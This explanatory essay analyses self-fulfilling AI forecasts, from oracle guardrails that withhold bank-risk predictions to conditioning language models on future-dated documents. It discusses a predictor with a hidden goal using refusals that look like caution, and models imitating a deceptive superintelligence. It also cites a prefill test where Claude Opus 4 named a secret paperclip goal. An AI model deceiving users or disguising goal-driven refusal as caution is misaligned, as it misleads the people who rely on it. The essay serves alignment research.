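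Letting an oracle stay silent also gives it a choice it wouldn't otherwise have. At the bank, where 12% is the only self-consistent forecast, an oracle that must answer honestly can only say 12%. If it may refuse whenever it likes, it can choose between a 12% risk of failure, by answering, and a 6% risk, by staying silent.

Withholding a forecast can also reveal it. Suppose a predictor covers 100 banks, of which 20 are weak. A sound bank has a 2% chance of failing. A weak bank has a 20% chance if depositors treat it like any other bank, and 30% if they know it is weak. The predictor publishes "2%" for each sound bank and says nothing about the weak ones to protect them. This works at first. But once depositors notice that the predictor is silent only about weak banks, they learn as much from a missing forecast as they would have from "30%", and the risk rises to 30% anyway.

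The same thing happens when there are many levels of risk. If the predictor is silent about every bank with a risk above 10%, depositors will assume that each of those banks has the group's average risk. Banks just above 10% then look worse than they are and would prefer the predictor to publish their numbers. If it does, the average for the remaining banks rises, and the safest of those would want their numbers published too. This can continue until the predictor is silent only about the worst banks.

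Silence reveals less if it can also have an innocent explanation. Suppose the predictor also lacks the information to judge 20 of the sound banks, so that only half of the 40 banks it says nothing about are weak. Depositors can then be less sure that any one of those banks is weak, but they now suspect 20 sound banks too.

A guardrail could alternate between withholding and releasing the same forecast here. While depositors ignore silence, publishing "30%" for a weak bank raises its risk from 20% to 30%, an added risk of 0.54. If α is 0.5, the guardrail withholds the forecast. Once depositors understand what silence means, the risk is 30% either way and the added risk is zero, so a guardrail trained on newer records would release the forecast. If depositors then stopped reading anything into silence, withholding would protect weak banks again. The guardrail compares release with silence for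 one question, with the system's treatment of every other question held fixed, but depositors interpret silence from the whole pattern.

### Fixed rules and case-by-case refusal

Withholding an answer can reveal information even when the rule for withholding it is announced in advance. The guardrail's rule is fixed and open to audit, yet readers can infer from each refusal that the predicted harm was above the limit. To keep a refusal from revealing anything about a particular bank, the rule must not depend on the answer for that bank.

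| When the predictor is silent | What silence tells depositors about a bank | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always, for questions about individual banks | Nothing | Depositors get no reassurance about the 80 sound banks and no warning about the 20 weak ones |
| For half the banks, chosen at random | Nothing | The predictor still identifies about ten weak banks |
| Whenever a forecast would add too much risk | The bank is probably weak | Silence stops protecting weak banks once depositors understand it |
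| Whenever it decides to be, case by case | Whatever depositors guess about its reasons | Nobody can check whether a refusal was justified |

The FDIC's refusal to name the banks on its problem list is close to the first rule. The agency also doesn't confirm that a bank is off the list, so people can't infer a bank's status from the agency's silence.

Case-by-case refusal can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. For example, a question that seems harmless might have an answer that helps somebody carry out an attack. But this flexibility also lets a predictor with a hidden goal withhold any forecast that would get in its way, and each refusal would look like caution.

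For a predictor that people don't fully trust, it seems better to fix the forbidden topics in advance and let people outside the system make exceptions. They could record their reasons for auditors, and could send a withheld forecast privately to someone able to act on it, such as a bank supervisor. Exceptions would still reveal something, but if they are rare, most silences would reveal nothing. Timing also matters, because depositors would probably take a new rule against answering questions about banks as bad news if it were introduced during a banking crisis.

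## Questions about a future shaped by other predictors and advanced AI

A developer can control what one system publishes, but people may also be reading other forecasts of the same event. Even a predictor that gains nothing from its own influence has to account for how those forecasts could affect the event.

### Several oracles at once

A counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, forecasts 6% for the bank whose risk of failing is 0.06 + 0.5p. Suppose two companies each ask their own oracle about this bank. Each company independently hides a random 1% of its oracle's answers, and depositors act on the average of the forecasts they can read.

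When the first oracle's answer stays hidden, depositors nearly always still see the second oracle's answer, b. The first oracle's best answer a is then:

a = 0.99 × (0.06 + 0.5b) + 0.01 × 0.06

If b is 6%, the first oracle should answer just under 9%. The second oracle should then answer 10.4%, and so on until both answer 11.9%, which is almost the self-consistent forecast of 12%. Hiding an oracle's answers removes its own influence from its training but not the other oracle's.

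The result is worse in the example of the newspaper forecasting a bank run, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. If the chance of a run is 50% without a published forecast, the two oracles can settle at about 11% if their first answers were low, or about 89% if they were high. Neither oracle gains from a run, and nobody chooses which number they settle on.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. It points out that with several oracles, hiding one answer at a time achieves little because it barely changes what people read.

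The companies could share a single random draw, so that their answers are all hidden on the same questions. Each oracle would then answer 6%. But every company would lose its answers to those questions, and one outsider with a separate predictor would bring the problem back. With separate draws, they could limit scoring to the questions where both answers stayed hidden, but that is one question in 10,000.

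The Scientist AI's Predictor could forecast the effect of releasing any particular pair of answers. However, Bengio and colleagues prove their safety bound for a single Predictor and leave the interaction of several to future work.

### An oracle that assumes it does not exist

A developer could instead train an oracle to predict a world in which it does not exist. But people in that world would still want an answer, so *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the oracle may predict that they will build a replacement and ask it the same question. If the replacement also assumes that it does not exist, it predicts another replacement, and so on.

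For the bank, the forecast depends on how many replacements the oracle considers:

| Replacements in the chain | The original oracle's forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 11.8% |

The longer the chain, the closer the oracle gets to the self-consistent forecast, which its developers were trying to avoid.

They could stop this by having the oracle predict a world where nobody can build one. But nobody knows how to train for that, because no hidden trial can take place in such a world. It is also unclear what counts as an oracle, since human forecasters can start asset bubbles without any machine. The answer might also be of little use, because a world without AI could still produce good research on AI safety but not a policy for delaying the deployment of advanced AI.

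### Trusting another predictor

Maxwell's 2019 post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a predictor can reach a self-consistent forecast without any model of itself. Suppose predictor A writes a story about the future and revises it to be as plausible as possible. A has evidence that another predictor, B, is nearly always right and that depositors will read B's forecast for the bank.

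A first assumes that B will announce 6%, but depositors would react to that announcement in a way that makes it wrong, which conflicts with B's record of accuracy. A keeps revising its prediction of B's announcement until it reaches 12%, a forecast that would still be right after depositors react. A therefore also answers 12%, even if nobody will ever read A's answer.

If B is reliable, 12% is the right forecast. The newspaper's bank is a harder case because A could write a consistent story around 10%, 60% or 90%, so its choice depends on details of its search. If B forecasts by the same method and relies on A's record, the two systems could together determine whether the bank suffers a run, although neither has a goal or any knowledge of itself.

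When a reader asked for the steps of the argument, Maxwell conceded that the process might not always end this way, because a revision that makes B right could make the rest of the story less plausible. But a story in which B is right will be among the most plausible, so a thorough search will tend to find it. For example, if a program kept a million candidate stories and repeatedly discarded the least likely, the stories in which B was wrong would tend to disappear.

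Maxwell suggests first asking what will happen if everybody ignores the predictor's forecast, and perhaps the forecasts of all other powerful predictors too. The client can then ask what will happen after each action people might take.

This works only if the predictor accepts the condition without inferring a cause for it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model conditioned on being ignored might infer that a deceptive AI had already taken control. A less suspicious condition is that people promised to ignore the answer if a particular number came up in a random draw, and it did. But the model might then infer that an AI had tampered with the draw.

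Even if people ignore one model's answer, another system may forecast what that answer would have been and publish it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the predicted world probably must contain no powerful AI.

### Asking for a document from the future

Hubinger and colleagues mainly discuss language models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in documents collected largely from the internet. A prompt then acts as a condition, and the model predicts what probably comes next given that the prompt's text exists. Somebody could supply the title, website and date of a research paper from 2056, hoping to read the research 30 years early.

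The model might treat a paper dated 2056 as fiction written today, because its training data contains no text from the future. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 to judge whether newspaper articles were genuine, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its judgments were inconsistent. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

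Developers could label all the training text with its date and source, or train the model on documents in date order. But the time between one document and the next would usually be short, so the model might learn to predict next week's text without learning to predict text from 2056.

If the training works, the model has to infer who wrote the paper. The later the date, the more likely the author is an AI system, possibly one with harmful aims, which the model would then imitate. Unusually high quality also makes an AI author more likely. For example, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but almost certainly came from a computer by 2022.

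Suppose the model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that a harmful superhuman AI already exists and a 1 in 10 chance that one will exist by 2056. If such an AI exists, it will write whatever document the client asks for, to mislead the client. Otherwise, harmless authors are certain to write an ordinary article. They have a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing up a major breakthrough within a year and a 1 in 5 chance by 2056.

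| Document | Chance that a harmless author writes it | Chance that a harmful AI writes it | Harmful AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary article, next year | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary article, 2056 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Breakthrough, next year | 0.001% | 0.01% | 91% |
| Breakthrough, 2056 | 18% | 10% | 36% |

The last column gives the probability that the model is imitating a harmful AI. A later date raises that probability for an ordinary article but lowers it for the breakthrough, because harmless authors have more time to make the discovery.

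These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a harmful AI would write the document. If the chance of that were only 1 in 100, the 91% would fall to 9%. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such an AI would have a reason to publish a false solution to a safety problem if it expected people to ask predictors for one, but we can only guess how often it would do this.

The model's imitation of a harmful superintelligence can be dangerous even if the model isn't superhuman. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher whose advice nobody should trust because they are trying to write exactly what a harmful superintelligence would write. For most of their analysis, they assume that reading such a document is always fatal. This seems too strong for a weak model, which can only include tricks it can work out. But even a harmless imitation would be useless as research if its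 imagined author wanted to mislead the reader.

### Conditions meant to exclude a harmful author

The simplest precaution is to ask only for documents dated in the near future. This works for an ordinary article but not for a breakthrough, because a breakthrough that soon is less likely to have a human author. A near date also doesn't affect the chance that a harmful AI already exists.

Researchers could split a large project into many small requests, each for something people could plausibly write within a year. But if each request carries an independent 0.01% risk of producing a harmful document, 10,000 requests would produce one on average. Putting the finished pieces into a new prompt would also be unsafe, because a year's research appearing overnight is even less likely than the same research appearing over a year, so the model would assign a higher probability to an AI author.

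Another option is to describe a world where AI development has stopped. Hubinger and colleagues suggest prompts containing news of destroyed chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, or a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. Suppose the model assigns such a war a 1% chance and the survivors a 5% chance of making the breakthrough by 2056, so the chance of both is 0.05%. If the war prevents any new superhuman AI, the only possible harmful author is a superhuman AI that already exists, which has a 0.01% chance. Its share of the probability is 17%, down from 36% without the war.

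But a prompt can contain only observations, such as news reports, and a superhuman AI could fake the reports as well as the research. If the model assigns the war a probability of only 1 in 10,000, a harmful AI's share rises to 95%. The client therefore needs to know the model's probability for the war, which may differ greatly from the client's own estimate.

The third option is to ask about an alternative past. One way is to train a model only on text from before a certain date, when a superhuman AI was less likely to exist, and ask about the years between then and now. This lowers the starting risk but gives up all the later training data.

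The other way is to train the model on all the data and describe in the prompt a past that didn't happen, such as a nuclear war in 2020. Text from 2022 in the training data is strong evidence that there was no such war, so the model may treat the prompt as fiction or infer that a deceptive AI manipulated the past. The model's existence is also evidence about history. If the model uses that evidence, it may fill in the alternative past with events that lead to its own creation, which would put advanced AI back into the world.

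Removing AI-written text from the training data wouldn't fully solve the problem either, since a harmful AI could still influence the data by persuading people what to write. Hubinger and colleagues' last suggestion is to ask the model only for work that people could plausibly produce. They accept that conditioning is no longer safe for tasks beyond the ability of any group of humans. Even within that limit, the precautions help least when people most need them, because a model imitates harmful AI more often when it predicts that such AI will be common.

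### What the argument assumes about language models

The argument assumes that a language model infers what kind of world and author produced a text and continues the text accordingly. It also assumes that the model still does this after developers train it further to act as an assistant.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) collect evidence for a similar view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the assistant. In one test, Claude Opus 4 was given a prewritten start to its response that mentioned hiding a secret goal. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal.

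This is a small version of the problem Hubinger and colleagues describe, because the opening words implied a harmful AI and the model continued the text to match. But a secret goal is a much stronger hint than a date or an impressive result. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how fully their account explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

Writing about harmful AI could be self-fulfilling. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) discusses how text about misaligned AI may make a model more likely to behave badly when a prompt asks it to act as an AI. The model could then associate harmful behaviour with AI authors, regardless of how real AI systems turn out to behave.

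Assistant training may make the model less likely to imitate an inferred author. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), pretrained models can adopt a personality that fits the context, but assistant training favours one consistent voice and removes this flexibility. An assistant asked for a paper from 2056 might therefore write its own idea of such a paper.

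However, the other personalities may not disappear. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to four character traits. In the model OLMo-3, these patterns appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Assistant training changed how the model expressed the traits, but researchers could still use the patterns to change its behaviour afterwards.

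Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, returned to the subject in November 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks the evidence since 2023 supports the view that pretraining produces predictors rather than agents with goals. He has lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone causes catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%. But he still expects more capable models to shift from imitating fictional AI to imitating their best guess at a real superintelligence, because they will be better at imitating one.

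He is more worried about reinforcement learning on long tasks such as running a business. This training rewards a model for its results, and enough of it could turn a predictor into an agent that pursues its own goals. Choosing the right condition would then no longer be enough to make the model's answer safe.

None of this work directly tests whether a later date makes a model more likely to imitate a harmful AI. Hubinger and colleagues give one suggestive example, in which GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI by crediting it to "an AI writer". But that version had received further training, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. A better test would give a purely pretrained model versions of one article that differ in date and quality, and measure the probability it assigns to each kind of author.

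### Asking for a probability or a document

Someone who wants to know whether a bank will still exist in 2056 could ask a model for the probability or ask it to generate a newspaper from that year. The newspaper would present one of many possible futures as fact, without indicating how likely it is. If the model gives the bank a 30% chance of failing by then, about 30 of 100 generated newspapers should describe a world where it has failed.

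The newspaper also contains what its imagined author chose to write, which may be false. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between a source claiming that the bank failed and the bank having failed. Their Predictor must consider the truth of each claim as a possible explanation for why somebody made it. The training data contain few confirmed facts outside science, so Bengio and colleagues assume that what the Predictor learns about facts will carry over to other subjects.

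An author who intends harm can also do much less with a probability than with a long document, which could contain a persuasive argument or computer code with a hidden fault. But a probability for 2056 will usually be little more accurate than the base rate.

A language model asked for a number may not give its own estimate. It may write "30%" because a newspaper columnist would. The client needs a model whose developers trained it to give its own probabilities and checked them against outcomes.

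Before requesting a document from such a model, the client could ask how likely the event described in the prompt is and how likely it is that a harmful AI already exists. If the two probabilities are similar, the document is too risky to request. This check is harder for an alternative past, because the model already has evidence that the event didn't happen.
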